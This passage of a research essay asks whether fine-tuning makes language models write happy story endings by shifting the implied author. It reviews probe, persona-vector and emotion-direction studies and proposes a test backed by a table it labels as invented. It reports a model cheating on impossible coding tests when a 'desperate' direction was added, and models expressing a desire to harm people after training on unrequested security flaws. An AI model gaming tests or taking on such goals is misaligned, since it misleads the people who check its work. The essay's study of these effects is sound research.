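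The researchers looked inside one model, Llama 2 7B. A simple classifier, or probe, used the model's activations to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The probe did better on the tuned version's own text than on the base version's. They describe this as thinking ahead, but acknowledge that the tuned text is easier to predict anyway.

*Predicting vs. Acting* also found that the tuned models were worse than their base models at predicting existing text in all nine collections tested, and that further training on those collections didn't close the gap. This result is more relevant to the two hypotheses, because a moderate shift in author weights should make prediction only slightly worse. If tuning lowers the weight of bleak authors from 50% to 10%, the probability of a whole document can fall by at most a factor of five, however long it is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about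 0.16% per token. A tilt of 4 can lower the probability by at most a factor of four. The paper describes the actual losses as significant, so tuning probably changed these models in some further way. Sharpening is a good candidate because the loss it causes can grow with every token.

### Characters as directions

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find a character trait in a model's activations and adjust it. As Lambert explains, the calculation is a subtraction:

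persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a trait's vector while the model writes strengthens that trait, and subtracting it weakens it. According to Marks and colleagues, this works for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can also move a model along these vectors.

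That is roughly how a shifted prior would look inside the model. Tuning would move the expected author toward cheerfulness, ten harsh pages would move it back, and both changes would appear along one direction. A model that rarely writes as a harsh author may still represent one. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use persona vectors to audit open models because they argue that prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviors a model hides or resists.

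The most detailed map of characters comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, then averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a line from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average for the roles.

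In a similar map of traits, "calm" and "methodical" are at the assistant's end, and "bitter" and "mercurial" are at the opposite end. "Dramatic" and "subversive" also point away from the assistant. An author with the assistant's traits might well write stories with little conflict. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the roles least like the default assistant.

Moving the models along the axis changed what they wrote:

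- A slight push away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully. Told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer.
- A much stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.
- A push toward the assistant made characters milder. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. It now suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

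The eco-extremist's answer shows how a single direction could remove the conflict from a scene. But Lu and colleagues studied answers to questions and did not measure how stories end.

The axis seems to exist before tuning. When the researchers added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them continue "My job is to", the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often.

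The models mostly stayed close to their assistant persona in conversations about writing, but requests for a specific authorial voice moved them away from it. If tuned models end stories happily because they write as an assistant, happy endings should become less common the further a request moves them from that persona. Researchers could test this with existing tools.

### Less exuberant and more gloomy

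The clearest internal evidence on mood doesn't suggest that tuning makes a model cheerful. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. To get each direction, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt that emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

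They then compared the base and tuned versions of Claude just before the assistant's reply to a range of prompts. Tuning increased activity along directions such as brooding, reflective, gloomy and sad, and reduced it for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic and spiteful. Both valence and arousal fell. This resembles OLMo's story continuations, in which tuning reduced anger and slightly increased sadness, although Claude was about to answer a user, not write fiction.

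These directions mostly follow the emotion of the current passage. The researchers also looked for a lasting representation of emotion by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker didn't express it. When the speaker was writing a story, the classifier chose correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers didn't trust it. This experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps track of an author's mood throughout a story or works it out again at each sentence.

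Emotion directions can also affect decisions without affecting tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" direction and about 70% when they added it. In one example of cheating, the model's text showed no sign of desperation. A direction could also change what Anders does without making the prose any warmer, so a study of stories would have to record plot and tone separately.

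### Why tuning might select a character

One reason to expect tuning to select an existing character, according to Marks and colleagues, is that adapting the base model's ability to imitate people is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch.

Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior outside that task. Models trained to insert unrequested security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but only unrequested flaws suggest that its author is malicious.

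The same reasoning could apply to stories. If raters reward warm endings, training might raise the probability the model assigns to a warm sort of writer, who would also avoid cruelty and explain the moral. Rewarding one feature could then change all three, even in stories unlike those the raters saw. This is the shifted prior's most useful prediction, because there is no obvious reason that a reward for happy endings alone would lead to more stated morals.

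Claude's coin-flip predictions complicate the argument. In one prompt, heads meant that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. When the text stopped just before the result, the tuned model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result about 50%. The tuned model was continuing the user's message, so the assistant's voice alone doesn't explain the skew toward heads.

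Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, that the assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model may have learned to predict situations in which things go the way the assistant would like. The last explanation would fit happy endings well, because the model would predict good outcomes whoever was telling the story. Researchers could test it on fiction by writing a story in which a consistently harsh narrator describes a coin toss that determines whether Anders drowns, then checking which result the model predicts.

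### An internal test for stories

A model's activations at the end of a prefix are the same for every continuation, because the only random step is sampling the next token. They can reflect how likely a happy ending is, but not which ending a particular sample will reach. Later in the story, the activations differ between samples, but by then the text may already reveal the ending. A probe is therefore informative only if it predicts the ending better than a good predictor that sees only the text.

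*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for events within stories. It uses 2,000 stories that four tuned models wrote in response to "Write a long story", and includes an exploratory attempt to change later events by adjusting activations in a tuned OLMo model. But its labels record only whether a change happens within a character, between characters or in the wider world. Anders confessing to Marit and Anders threatening her could both count as changes between characters, so the labels can't separate happy endings from unhappy ones. The paper also has no base models for comparison.

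A fuller test could use the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3. To find an author direction, researchers would subtract the average activations for harsh prefixes from those for warm prefixes that tell the same events. They would then set the tuned model's position along that direction to the base model's and let it finish the stories. For each outcome, they would calculate

share explained = (tuned − adjusted) ÷ (tuned − base)

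These invented results would favor a shifted prior:

| Outcome | Base | Tuned | Tuned, after adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy endings | 55% | 83% | 58% | 89% |
| Stories with a stated moral | 50% | 75% | 55% | 80% |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 12% | 6% | 11% | 83% |

A single author direction would account for most of the change in ending, moral and tone. If adjusting the model along that direction restored conflict but left happy endings at 80%, the endings would need another explanation. Adjusting the model by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect came from disturbing it at all.

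To test for steering, the researchers would look for a representation of the ending inside the model and weaken it early in the story. If Anders then sat down to talk less often, that would show that the representation influences the plot. Next, they would leave the representation unchanged and insert a sentence in which Anders burns the log. A model that steers should still represent a happy ending and write a different path to it.

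A model imitating a romance novelist could also do all of this, so the researchers would have to repeat the steering test on both versions of the model with the author direction fixed at its harsh end. If only the tuned version still moved its stories toward a happy ending, the goal probably wouldn't come from the author it was imitating. Warm authors and happy endings often occur together in human fiction, so the two directions will probably overlap, and the researchers would have to remove the overlap before adjusting either one.

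No published study seems to have run this test on story endings. Finding neither direction would be weak evidence against both hypotheses, because a model can store information in forms that simple subtraction can't detect.
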